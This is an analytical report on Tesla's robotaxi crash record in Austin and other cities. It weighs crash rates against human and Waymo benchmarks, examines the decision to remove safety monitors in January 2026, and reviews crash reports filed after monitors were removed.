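The national average may also count each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. If two people each drive 500,000 miles and then hit each other, together they have had one crash in a million miles, but each driver has had one in 500,000. The robotaxi rate is per vehicle, because every collision counts in full against the robotaxi. If the national rate is per crash and the average crash involves, say, 1.7 vehicles, the average distance between crashes for a human driver falls again, to about 130,000 miles. The robotaxis would then crash a little more than twice as often as people, rather than eight times as often.

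This calculation is only an illustration, since the 1.7 is an assumption and the estimates of unreported crashes are rough. The comparison also remains uneven because the robotaxi reports include the lightest contacts, many of which even a good survey of human drivers' unreported crashes would miss.

### The senators' letter

On 16 June 2026, after a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the safety statistics that Tesla uses to promote Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In their letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), they accused Tesla of choices that "systematically inflate" the software's advantage over human drivers. The letter concerns privately owned cars and does not discuss the Austin crash rate, but Electrek's human benchmark of 229,000 miles comes from the same statistics.

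The senators' main complaint was that Tesla compares crashes in its own fleet in which an air bag deployed with national data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Cars often need a tow after crashes that don't set off an air bag, so the national rate comes out higher and Tesla looks better. In their letter, the senators note that federal data include a separate category for air-bag deployments, which Tesla could have used.

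The same mismatch probably affects the figure for minor collisions. Tesla multiplied a national rate based on tow-aways by a ratio based on air-bag crashes in its own cars. This would overstate how often Americans have minor collisions, so they would actually drive more than 229,000 miles between them. Tesla's number may therefore have been too favorable to the company when critics used it against the robotaxis, though they compared it with a far broader count of crashes.

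The letter also criticizes Tesla for attributing a crash to its software only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. The shorter window matters for privately owned cars, whose drivers may take over when they see a crash coming. It doesn't affect the robotaxi count, because Tesla files those reports under NHTSA's rule. The senators also complain about missing data from badly damaged cars, which is unlikely to matter for crashes as minor as these.

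The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose how many vehicles they run and how far those vehicles travel, along with road type, operating conditions and crash severity. Readers could then get Austin's mileage without estimating it from a chart that may include San Francisco. NHTSA had turned down similar requests for mileage three weeks before the senators' request.

### Waymo in the same city

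Comparing the robotaxis with Waymo's cars in Austin avoids several of these problems. Both companies operate automated driving systems and report crashes under the same order, so a scraped curb counts equally for each. Waymo's cars carry no monitors, which should put Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison, since Tesla's monitors presumably prevented some crashes.

Comparing Tesla and Waymo by incidents per car is nearly worthless, because a car that works all day has far more chances to crash than one that is mostly parked. By February, Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and about 50 reported incidents, or one for every four cars, according to the Bloomberg figures in EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla had one for every three cars in its active fleet of roughly 42.

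Distance is a better basis for comparison. Gioino reports that Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles in Austin through September 2025, and Electrek counted 51 Waymo incidents there. That is about one incident per 124,000 miles, so Tesla's rate of one per 57,000 is about 2.2 times as high. Because both counts are subject to chance, the ratio could be from about 1.2 to 3.9. If Tesla drove 500,000 miles instead of 800,000, the ratio rises to about 3.5.

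However, Waymo's mileage count stops in September, while its incident count continues into the winter. It is also unclear whether the 51 incidents go back to the start of Waymo's service or only to June 2025, when NHTSA began a new data file under the current rule. If they go back to the start, the matching distance is longer than 6.34 million miles, and Waymo's rate is lower than one incident per 124,000 miles. If they begin in June, the calculation should exclude the miles driven before then and include those driven after September.

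Waymo's crash rate would be as high as Tesla's headline rate only if its cars had driven just 2.9 million miles or so in the period that the incidents cover. Over seven months, that is fewer than 70 miles a day for each of 200 cars, which seems low for a busy robotaxi, although the fleet may have been smaller at first. So Waymo's cars probably crashed less often per mile. But Electrek exaggerated when it claimed that they had driven "orders of magnitude more miles" in Austin. Through September, they had driven about eight times Electrek's estimate for Tesla, or about 13 times the lower estimate of 500,000 miles.

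In autumn 2025, Electrek compared Tesla's four crashes over 250,000 miles, or one per 62,500, with Waymo's 1,267 crashes nationwide over 125 million miles, or one per 98,600. This comparison understated the gap between the companies for two reasons. At least three more Tesla crashes had already happened but were not yet in the public file, and many of Waymo's crashes dated from before June 2025, when the broader reporting rule applied.

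Even a well-matched comparison in Austin wouldn't isolate the quality of the software. The two services may run at different hours and on different streets, and a company can keep its cars away from difficult junctions. A robotaxi driving downtown at night will encounter more pedicabs and drunk drivers than one driving in the suburbs at noon. Neither company's crash reports include the mileage by hour or neighborhood needed to adjust for these differences.

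### What a fair benchmark would need

Koopman cites a peer-reviewed paper from January 2025 as evidence that researchers now have better methods of comparison than the one Tesla uses. His objections to Tesla's statistics imply that a fair test would compare crashes of the same severity, on the same kinds of road and in cars of similar age, and that outsiders should be able to check the data.

Severity is the easiest of these to get right for robotaxis, because some outcomes mean much the same thing whoever is driving. Air-bag deployment is a clear event, whereas a scraped mirror counts as a "crash" only if somebody has to report it. Koopman notes that Waymo claims 79% fewer air-bag crashes than human drivers, using a benchmark he calls much more nuanced than Tesla's. Electrek cites reductions of 80% in crashes causing injury and 91% in crashes causing serious injury, from research it calls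 independent, but it is worth checking how much of the data and analysis came from Waymo.

A test of this kind would give no clear answer for Tesla's first 14 crashes. None of them is known to have set off the robotaxi's air bags, but that is weak evidence of safety. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has about one major collision in 500,000 miles away from highways, and would have none over that distance more than a third of the time. Two of the reports list the Tesla as towed, probably by mistake. Even if both entries were correct, chance could easily produce two tow-aways when one was expected.

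Serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes many miles of driving. Tesla would need about 1.5 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its cars had fewer of them than the average driver on such roads. By mid-January 2026, the Austin fleet had probably driven about a third of that distance.

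## The January 2026 decision to remove monitors

When Tesla gave its first driverless rides on 22 January 2026, the public could see reports of nine of the 14 robotaxi crashes that had happened by then, though Tesla almost certainly knew of them all. Tesla did not need permission to remove the monitors, so no regulator had to decide beforehand whether the crashes were a reason to wait.

### From the first promise to the first ride

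In January 2025, Musk told investors that the Austin service would open in June with "no one in the car", Fortune (2025) reported. It opened with a monitor in every car. Musk then said repeatedly that driverless rides would begin before the end of the year. In July, he suggested that autonomous Teslas might be available to about half of all Americans by the same deadline, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted as *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By October, he had narrowed his forecast to "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by year-end, according to The Motley Fool.

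In December, someone posted a video of a robotaxi driving through Austin with nobody inside. Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing "with no occupants in the car", according to Gizmodo. Paying riders still had a monitor with them, but Musk said the same month that driverless rides were "three weeks away", InsideEVs reported.

Rides without in-car monitors began on 22 January, three weeks after the year-end deadline. Musk announced them on X, and Elluswamy added that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet" and would raise the proportion over time. Levin (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*, took the post as confirmation that members of the public could get one of these cars.

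Tesla's shares rose about 4% that day. Electrek argued that the real purpose of such announcements was to raise the share price. Tesla had commercial reasons to hurry and a year of promises to keep. But it had also let the deadline pass, which suggests that someone at the company was willing to wait.

### Chase cars and a single driverless car

A rider's video showed two of the first driverless cars, each with a black Tesla following closely, according to Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026). Electrek concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors into the following cars, where they were ready to intervene.

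That is plausible, but Tesla had not explained what the chase cars were for. The rider who filmed them, Joe Tegtmeyer, thought they were there "for validation", according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. Someone in a chase car can't reach the robotaxi's brake pedal or touchscreen, so to prevent a crash they would need a way to stop it by radio, and would have to spot the hazard from behind with the robotaxi blocking part of the view. A chase car would have been little use against the chain or the trailer hitch. It would be more useful after a breakdown, when an employee could walk up and drive the robotaxi away.

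A chase car can also shield the robotaxi from rear-end collisions. In three of the 14 crashes, an SUV or a scooter hit the robotaxi from behind. If a chase car had been following, it would probably have been hit instead. A crash-free record from escorted rides would therefore be weak evidence of how a robotaxi performs alone.

The driverless fleet stayed tiny for at least two months. In mid-March, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) put the Austin fleet at about 35 cars, using data from people who had reverse-engineered Tesla's ride-hailing app. Only one driverless car ran at a time, in a small part of the service area. Crowdsourced tracking can miss cars, but it is unlikely to have missed a sizable driverless fleet. An ice storm had also shut down the whole service for several days in January.

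Tesla had registered 42 cars with the state by late May, all of them Model Ys according to the Miami Herald. That number is an upper limit for driverless cars in Austin, because it covers all of Texas and some registered cars may not be on the road.

### What Tesla, NHTSA and the public knew

Bloomberg's first version of the January story mentioned eight crashes. A later version, which Transport Topics reprinted as *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026), gave nine, the number of crashes from July to November in NHTSA's file. Tesla had redacted every crash narrative. The remaining five crashes, one from December and four from January, appeared in mid-February.

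Tesla must have known of those five crashes before it filed the reports, so the filing date matters. The current public records don't show when Tesla first filed them. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the bus crash report gives March 2026 as the submission date, but that is when Tesla refiled it with a readable narrative.

The release schedule is a better guide to the dates each file covers. If the monthly files still ran about a month behind, as they did in NHTSA's log, the February file stopped around 15 January. This is consistent with Electrek's description of the March file as covering the second half of January and the first half of February.

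The five reports are also numbered consecutively, from 13644 to 13648, even though NHTSA seems to number reports from all companies in one series. Tesla therefore probably filed them together. Report 13647, which covers the December crash, is missing from the January entries in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*. If Tesla learned of that crash in December, its report was due by 15 January. So Tesla very likely knew of all five crashes at least a week before the first driverless ride.

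The fifteenth crash, into a barricade, probably happened later in January than the others, since Tesla did not file it with them, but NHTSA doesn't publish the day. If it happened before the 22nd, Tesla would have known almost immediately, because a monitor was in the car and a remote operator was driving it.

| On 22 January 2026 | Tesla | NHTSA | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes known | At least 14 | 14 | 9 |
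| Accounts of what happened | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miles driven in Austin | Yes | Not required | 250,000 by October, then estimates |
| How often monitors stepped in | Presumably | Not required | No |

NHTSA had the full narratives, because Tesla's redactions applied only to the public copies.

The cars in all 14 crashes had a monitor on board, according to Alvarez's summary of the narratives. Electrek (2026) found the same for all 17 crashes through March. In February, Bloomberg had written, in a story reprinted by Claims Journal, that it was "not immediately clear" whether any of the 14 crashes involved a car without a monitor. Dates alone couldn't have settled the question, since Tesla was already testing empty cars in December, when one of the 14 crashes happened. The narratives are Tesla's own accounts, but a false statement about who was in the car would be a serious risk because the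 regulator can demand the video.

### What permission Tesla needed

Tesla needed no specific permission to remove the monitors. Texas law already allowed an automated vehicle to drive with nobody inside if it could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and was registered and insured. Cities could not add their own rules, so Austin could not require monitors.

The state was tightening these rules, but not in time to affect the decision. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) requires a company to hold a state authorization before it carries passengers commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the detailed rules took effect. The last of those rules took effect on 27 February 2026, so the requirement became enforceable on 28 May, according to the Texas Department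 of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

Tesla had the permit it needed to run a ride-hailing company. CBT News reported that the permit was valid until August 2026 and covered rides with or without a safety driver.

Even if the new law had been in force, the 14 crashes would probably have made no difference to the department's approval. An applicant gives the department a written statement that its cars meet the legal conditions, including the ability to come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The department must approve a complete application, and the law does not require the company to submit its crash history, mileage or test results.

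The department can later suspend or restrict an authorization if a car is in unsafe condition and endangers the public. Under the law, a car endangers the public only if its driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to cause it. A scraped mirror clearly doesn't meet that standard, and a monitor's minor pain after a low-speed collision almost certainly doesn't either.

NHTSA's federal reporting order does not require a company to get approval before removing its monitors, and it sets no crash limit above which a company must keep them. NHTSA could have opened a defect investigation at any time and pressed for a recall, but the agency would have had to take the initiative.

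In California, Tesla would have needed a permit just to test without safety drivers. It had not applied for one by January, according to Claims Journal.

### Crashes that the monitors prevented

The monitored crash rate excludes any crashes that monitors prevented, so it is not a reliable forecast of the rate for cars without monitors.

At least one potentially severe crash may be missing from the file for this reason. In July 2025, a robotaxi carrying Tegtmeyer, the same rider who later filmed the chase cars, tried to cross a railroad as a locomotive approached. Tegtmeyer said the car "did not see that" and the monitor had to stop it, according to Fortune (2025). The software might still have braked at the last moment. The event became public because Tegtmeyer talked about it.

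To see how much these missing crashes could matter, suppose a fleet with monitors drives 500,000 miles and has 10 reported crashes. Let *a* be the number of crashes that monitors prevented for each one reported. If nothing else changes, the same fleet without monitors would have had 10 × (1 + *a*) crashes.

| Crashes prevented for each one reported (*a*) | Crashes without monitors | Miles per crash |
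|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 110 | about 4,500 |

All three fleets would have the same 10 crash reports while monitors were aboard. But a car driving 100 miles a day would crash about once every 16 months in the first fleet and about once every six weeks in the last.

The Austin narratives are a poor basis for estimating *a*, because crashes that monitors could easily prevent are mostly missing from them. A monitor in the passenger seat could have done little in most of the 14 crashes, but the crashes that monitors didn't prevent will tend to look unpreventable however useful the monitors were.

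The crashes that monitors prevented may also have been worse than the reported ones, because a monitor is much more likely to notice a train than a chain in the dark. If so, including them would change the expected severity as well as the crash rate, and a count of miles per crash wouldn't reflect the difference in severity.

Monitors can also contribute to crashes. If a monitor stops the car unnecessarily, another vehicle may hit it from behind. In the fence and barricade crashes, a remote operator was driving because the monitor had asked for help. Without monitors, those two crashes might not have happened, although the cars would still have been stuck.

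Tesla also sent its driverless cars to only some of the places the monitored cars went. On a few familiar streets, *a* could be much lower than across the whole city. These points make it likely that the monitored record understates the risk of an empty car on the same roads, but they aren't enough to work out by how much.

### Evidence that could have filled the gap

The obvious place to start would have been a log of each time a monitor stopped the car or took over, with the location, speed and reason. Tesla could have published monthly totals of these interventions without revealing anything about its software.

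Intervention totals alone would not be enough to estimate *a*, because a cautious monitor also stops cars that were about to stop anyway. Suppose the monitors in the invented fleet intervened 200 times. If one intervention in 100 prevented a crash, they prevented two crashes and *a* is 0.2, but if half of the interventions did, they prevented 100 and *a* is 10.

Simulation can narrow that range. Engineers take the recording of an intervention, remove the monitor's action and let the software continue, to see whether the car would have hit anything. The result depends partly on guesses about how other road users would have behaved, so simulation works best for fixed objects and less well for a truck driver who might have braked.

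A company can then use such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for Austin, Tesla would have stated how many crashes it considered acceptable, on which streets, and what it expected to happen after the monitors left. Outsiders could then have compared the later crashes with Tesla's threshold, even if they disagreed with it.

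Tesla does not appear to have published any of these before the first driverless rides. In March, Electrek noted that the company was still not disclosing monthly mileage or how often monitors intervened. Tesla may well have had good internal evidence. It had the recordings, and a company developing this software would presumably study why its employees kept stopping the cars.

The December tests with empty cars were better evidence than anything in the monitored record, because nobody was aboard to prevent a crash. They also seem to have gone well, which counts in Tesla's favor. Tesla had to report any crash that met the federal criteria, and every reported crash through March happened with a monitor in the car, so none came from these tests. Outsiders could not have known this until the narratives came out in May.

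The testing's value as evidence depends on its distance, which Tesla didn't publish. At the worst of the hypothetical rates, one crash per 4,500 miles, a fleet would still have an 80% chance of completing 1,000 test miles without a crash.

The slow start has the same limitation. If one driverless car at a time covered 100 miles a day from 22 January to mid-March, the service would have logged about 5,300 driverless miles. Even at the highest of the hypothetical crash rates, there would have been roughly a 30% chance of no crash over that distance. Starting with one car limits the harm if the software is bad, but it also makes it slower to find out whether the software is bad.

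### Did the crashes count against removing the monitors?

Electrek's strongest argument against removal combines the crash rate with the crashes that monitors prevented. The cars already seemed to be hitting things more often than human drivers do, even with an employee aboard to stop them. In March, Electrek argued that the monitors were presumably preventing further crashes, so the software's own crash rate had to be worse than the published one. The timing also looks bad because Tesla had reported five new crashes about a week before the first driverless rides, and in three of them its software had driven into a pole, a curb or a parked truck. These were not difficult situations, and a company might reasonably have fixed that problem before removing the only person in the car who could intervene.

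Electrek is right about the direction of the error, but it had no way to estimate the size. Its argument is also somewhat at odds with its complaint in January that the monitors had only moved to another car. If chase cars protected the public about as well as monitors did, removing the monitors added little danger, and if they didn't, the cars were closer to driverless than Electrek acknowledged. Electrek did concede that the chase cars were certainly temporary, and it objected mainly to Musk's presenting the rides as a breakthrough.

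Tesla's defenders can point out that other road users hit the robotaxi in six of the 14 crashes, and that in the seven where its software drove into something, the damage appears to have been light and nobody was hurt. Alvarez stresses the absence of major injuries. Tesla then removed the monitors from only a few cars, which it had first tested empty, and kept someone driving behind them. Any company that plans to run cars without monitors has to start somehow, and it's hard to think of a much smaller start.

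Hurd (2026) reports in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that the software had also improved. Earlier versions of Full Self-Driving handed control to the driver as soon as they hit certain errors, while a recent version kept trying to recover by itself. A team had just driven a Tesla from Los Angeles to New York without a human takeover, and this recovery feature had saved the trip twice. Hurd thought this was probably why Tesla had become more confident.

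A car with no driver needs that ability, but it helps only when the software detects that something has gone wrong. Nothing in the narratives suggests that it did before the car touched the chain, the hitch or the pole. Fourteen minor crashes also can't rule out a rare severe one, and the incident at the railroad crossing is a reason to worry about that possibility.

The remaining view, that the crash record could not settle the matter, seems the most defensible. Fourteen crashes are too few for a precise rate, the mileage was uncertain, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the monitors had prevented. The public record was compatible with an *a* near zero, in which case the removal would have changed little, and with an *a* near 10, in which case it would have been reckless on any large scale.

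People who shared the road with these cars had not agreed to take part in a test, so Tesla was responsible for having better evidence than the crash reports before it removed the monitors. It may have had such evidence, but its behavior suggests it was not fully convinced, since almost two months later it was still running one driverless car at a time.

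## Crash reports filed after monitors were removed

Tesla's driverless rides produced no crash reports for more than three months. The public total was 15 crashes in March 2026, and the next three on record all happened in Austin with a monitor aboard.

### From 15 crashes to 43

Two of the three happened in March, and in both a vehicle drove into the robotaxi from behind. One robotaxi was waiting at a stop sign with a monitor and a passenger aboard when a truck moved forward and hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14630*. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14631* describes the other robotaxi waiting for an oncoming vehicle in a left-turn lane with a flashing yellow arrow when a car that had stopped behind it set off too early and hit it. In April, a pickup truck hit a robotaxi waiting at a red arrow in much the same way, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15017*.

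Hesitant driving can't explain the April crash, because nobody should move at a red arrow. It might have contributed to the March crashes, since the drivers behind could have expected the robotaxis to go. Tesla doesn't say how long either robotaxi had been waiting.

By July, Electrek had counted 22 reports, including four new ones from May and June. On 24 November, Brad Munchen's newsletter Motorhead put the total at 43, of which 19 happened with monitors and 24 without. The crashes without monitors began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

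Munchen's count is probably right, even though he is a critic of Tesla and his article's headline is that its robotaxis have become less safe than human drivers. His three driverless crashes for May match three individual reports. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Electrek separately found more than 40 robotaxi incidents. Both counts come from NHTSA's public file, so anyone can check them.

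The September figure may still rise. Tesla had until 15 October to report the less serious crashes it learned of in September, and until 15 November to report those it learned of in October. If NHTSA's releases still run about a month behind, the November file stopped in mid-October and would miss some of these reports.

Telling driverless crashes from monitored ones takes some inference, because Electrek found that Tesla usually left the operator field blank or listed an operator in the vehicle. The best clue is often whether the narrative mentions a monitor. Tesla's narratives for March and April do, while those from May onward mention only riders, if anyone.

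### Cities and car models

All of the first 14 crashes involved Model Ys in Austin. The driverless crashes are more varied, and individual reports and news coverage place at least ten of the 24:

| City | Car | Month | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Model Y | May | A construction truck reversed into the stopped robotaxi |
| Austin | Model Y | June | An SUV reversed into the robotaxi in a parking lot |
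| Austin | Model Y | June | An SUV changing lanes hit the robotaxi at a red arrow |
| Dallas | Model Y | May | The robotaxi hit a chain |
| Dallas | Model Y | September | The robotaxi drove over a pothole |
| Houston | Model Y | May | A remote operator drove into a tree stump |
| Austin | Cybercab | Probably September | Four crashes at 5 mph or less |

Robotaxi Tracker data cited by Electrek put the active fleets in June at about 16 cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Dallas and Houston together had two of the three May crashes and, by these June figures, well under half of the cars, but three crashes are far too few to rank the cities.

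Tesla had also opened its robotaxi service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa by late July. None of the ten crashes happened in Florida. A Cybercab did crash in Tampa, but a test driver was supervising it.

The Cybercab, a two-seater built without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin on 3 September. Loynds counts eight Cybercab crashes, four of them in driverless service. The other four involved test versions with steering wheels and pedals, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. In Philadelphia, a Cybercab hit a car on a highway at 53 mph, according to an Electrek extract in AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026).

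The reporting rules can explain much of the contrast in speeds, which Electrek took as a sign that Tesla's software struggles with speed. The test cars were using driver assistance, for which Tesla has to report only the more serious crashes. Tesla would have to report a light scrape at walking pace if the Cybercab was driverless, but not if a test driver was supervising. Electrek had also noted in July that Tesla kept its driverless cars off faster routes, which limits how fast they can be going when they crash.

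News coverage is also confusing about injuries. Loynds mentions a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that led to a hospital visit, but doesn't make clear whether the car was driverless. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both Cybercab injury crashes to runs with test drivers. That is probably correct, although a 5 mph crash doesn't fit well with the high-speed testing the article describes. Munchen found only one driverless crash with a hospitalization in August and September, and that was the Dallas pothole crash.

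The four driverless Cybercab crashes seem to be the low-speed ones Loynds lists. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph. Other vehicles hit two of the cars, one in a parking lot and one from behind in traffic. The fourth car crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph, which probably did little damage but put the car where people walk.

If all four Cybercab crashes happened in September, they accounted for four of that month's six driverless crashes, though Cybercabs were only a small share of Tesla's registered Texas robotaxis at the start of the month. The new model may have early faults, or Tesla may have used its Cybercabs much more heavily than its Model Ys.

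### The form that contradicts itself

Report 15342 covers the June crash in an Austin parking lot. Tesla wrote that the Model Y stopped behind an SUV, which then reversed into the front of the Tesla. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15342* gives the robotaxi's speed as 0 mph and lists one passenger aboard. But Electrek noticed that the field for the Tesla's movement is coded "Backing".

A clerical error is the most likely explanation. Whoever completed the form may have entered the SUV's movement instead of the robotaxi's, and Tesla had already reported a car as stopped when it hit a dog at 27 mph. Electrek suggested that the robotaxi might have been trying to back away from the SUV, but that would have been sensible driving, and it would be strange for Tesla to leave it out. A short clip from the front camera would show what happened.

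Tesla also marked the car as towed. Some of its earlier tow entries were wrong, but this one is probably correct because Tesla filed the crash as a five-day report, and a tow is the obvious reason a property-damage crash would need one. A tow doesn't necessarily mean the impact was hard. A monitor can drive a slightly damaged car away, while an empty car may have to wait for a truck. Removing the monitors could therefore make tows more common even if the crashes were no worse.

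The May crash with the construction truck was similar. The robotaxi followed the truck through a stretch of street narrowed by parked cars. The truck stopped abruptly and then reversed into the robotaxi's front right, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400*. The Tesla was not at fault in the usual sense, but a cautious driver might have waited for the truck to clear the gap before entering it. Most drivers would also have honked as the truck reversed, and Tesla doesn't mention a horn in either account.

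In the second June crash, the robotaxi was stopped at a red arrow when an SUV behind it pulled out to the right, hit a car in the next lane and then hit the robotaxi, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809*.

### A chain, some bollards and a pothole

In report 15399, a Model Y with nobody inside turned right into a parking lot entrance in Dallas at 5 mph and hit "a thin metal chain" stretched across it. A robotaxi with a monitor had hit a chain in almost the same way in Austin eight months earlier, so the Dallas crash shouldn't be blamed on the monitor's absence. But it does show that Tesla sent cars out empty without having eliminated a mistake it had known about since September 2025.

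A monitor could have done much more about the bollards. In August, a regular user of the Austin service posted a video of a Model Y attempting a right turn at a large intersection. The car drove into a corner closed off by bollards to protect pedestrians, sat there for several seconds, then hit two of the bollards as it pushed out between them. Street View images showed that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*.

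The pause is the most important detail because it would have given anyone inside time to see that the car was stuck and keep it from moving, whereas monitors had little or no warning in most of the 14 earlier crashes. It is unclear whether the software or a remote operator drove the car out.

No public information links the video to a particular NHTSA report. If the contact damaged the car or a bollard, Tesla probably had to report it, and it should appear in one of August's nine reports. If the bollards bent and sprang back without a mark, the contact might not meet NHTSA's definition of a crash. The record could then omit a car driving through a space reserved for pedestrians, even though it includes a scraped curb.

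The pothole crash led to the only hospitalization among the 24. A Model Y with two riders was going straight near a work zone in Dallas when it drove over the pothole at about 29 mph. One rider "alleged they sought medical care", in Tesla's words, reproduced by The Machine Record. Tesla coded the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization, but as in the slip-lane crash, the code doesn't establish that a doctor found an injury.

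By Munchen's count, three of the 43 crashes involved an injury. Monitors were hurt in the first two, so the Dallas rider is the first member of the public Tesla has reported hurt in a robotaxi. A human driver might easily have hit the same pothole, and a monitor with a stop button probably would not have helped at that speed. The pothole's depth and whether signs or cones marked it would matter more than whether a monitor was aboard.

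### "Zero notable incidents"

On 22 July, Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors, in six cities, with "zero notable incidents". He said any reports involved other vehicles "impacting us when we were stationary", according to Smart Cities Dive.

The second statement was wrong. By then Tesla had reported to NHTSA the crashes into the chain in Dallas and the tree stump in Houston, both stationary objects. Tesla might exclude the stump crash because a remote operator was driving, but its software was driving when the car hit the chain, and Tesla had filed that report by mid-June. The other three crashes from May and June with published accounts fit his description.

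"Zero notable incidents" is easier to defend, because Elluswamy didn't define "notable". None of those five reports records an injury, and a reasonable person could call a chain strike at 5 mph minor. But investors who heard both statements would have concluded that the driverless cars had never hit anything.

Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* disputed his claim by citing at least 17 incidents in government documents as of May. All 17 happened with monitors aboard, so they aren't evidence about the 380,000 driverless miles. Munchen's monthly figures show six driverless crashes in May and June and three more in July, some of which may have come after the call. That makes six to nine crashes before the call, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles.

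Elluswamy also used the mileage to argue that Tesla had disproved the experts who said safe driving needs lidar, radar and detailed maps. "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The distance is much too short to support that, because by Tesla's own figures for non-highway driving, an average person would have a nearly even chance of driving 380,000 miles without a major collision.

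### Two million driverless miles

Tesla announced a million driverless miles at the Cybercab launch on 3 September. By the end of that month, the total was close to 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles), eight times the figure a quarter earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's third-quarter results.

| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles to date | Driverless crashes to date |
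|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 September | 1 million | About 18 |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | 24 |

Tesla's total rose from 380,000 miles to a million in six weeks. Growth of 17% to 20% a week is enough to produce all three totals in the table, and Tesla had been reporting double-digit weekly growth for months. One reader of Electrek's article wondered whether Tesla had started including Cybercab test miles, which is possible but not needed to explain the increase. Including them would distort the crash rate if some of the testing took place on private roads, where NHTSA's order doesn't apply.

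The driverless cars had about 18 crashes in their first million miles, or one every 56,000, and six in nearly a million more, or roughly one every 160,000. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few crashes in the second half would be only about 1 in 90. Munchen writes that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. That may be true of August, when the monthly count tripled, but it isn't true of the driverless service as a whole.

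The fall in the crash rate looks like real improvement, though late reports for September could shrink it. Where the cars drove may also matter, because if the service grew mostly in quiet suburbs, the rate would have fallen without any change in the software.

### Before and after

Over the whole period, the driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the monitored cars had:

| Robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
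|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, using Electrek's mileage | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| With monitors, using a lower estimate for Austin | 14 | 500,000 | 36,000 | 21,000 to 65,000 |
| Driverless, to the end of September | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The driverless interval overlaps both of the others, but overlap is a crude test. If the two fleets had the same crash rate, the monitored cars would have at least 14 of the 38 crashes about one time in six using Electrek's mileage, so chance could easily explain the difference. Using 500,000 miles, the probability falls to about one in 80. Whether the driverless cars did clearly better therefore depends on the monitored mileage, which Tesla has never published.

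Even a clear difference would not mean that the monitors were useless. Removing a monitor can't make a car better at detecting a chain. If nothing else had changed, the driverless crash rate would equal the monitored rate multiplied by 1 + *a*, where *a* is the number of crashes that monitors prevented for each one reported. Based on the figures in the table, 1 + *a* is about 0.7 or 0.4, so *a* is negative, which would mean that the monitors caused more crashes than they prevented. They may have caused one or two, but it is far more likely that other things changed at the same time, by enough to hide any effect the monitors had.

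The streets also changed. A Reuters story in CTV News describes service in Miami, Houston, Orlando and Tampa as limited to outlying or less-trafficked neighborhoods. Suppose a monitored robotaxi on the driverless cars' streets would have crashed once every 171,000 miles, a third as often as in Austin. It would have had about 12 crashes in 2 million miles. The driverless cars had 24, so on those assumptions removing the monitors would have doubled the crash rate, even though the rate in the table went down. The one-third figure is invented, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to replace it.

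Operating hours matter for the same reason. Several of the monitored crashes happened between 1 and 4 a.m. Tesla at first stopped its driverless Cybercabs at 11 p.m., according to Loynds, and later began running robotaxis around the clock in every city. Keeping driverless cars off highways should have the opposite effect and make their crash rate look worse, because crashes are rarer per mile there, although any highway crash would probably be more serious.

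Tesla's software may well have improved too in the many months between the first monitored crashes and the summer of 2026. But the crash reports contain no public version numbers for matching crashes to updates.

Minor crashes may also be harder to detect without a monitor, who can report a bump at once. In an empty car, Tesla depends on sensors, remote staff or someone outside to notice. NHTSA says that automated cars tend to record and transmit crash data well, so Tesla should catch anything substantial. A light touch on a curb is easier to miss, and such contacts made up a good part of the crashes reported while monitors were in the cars.

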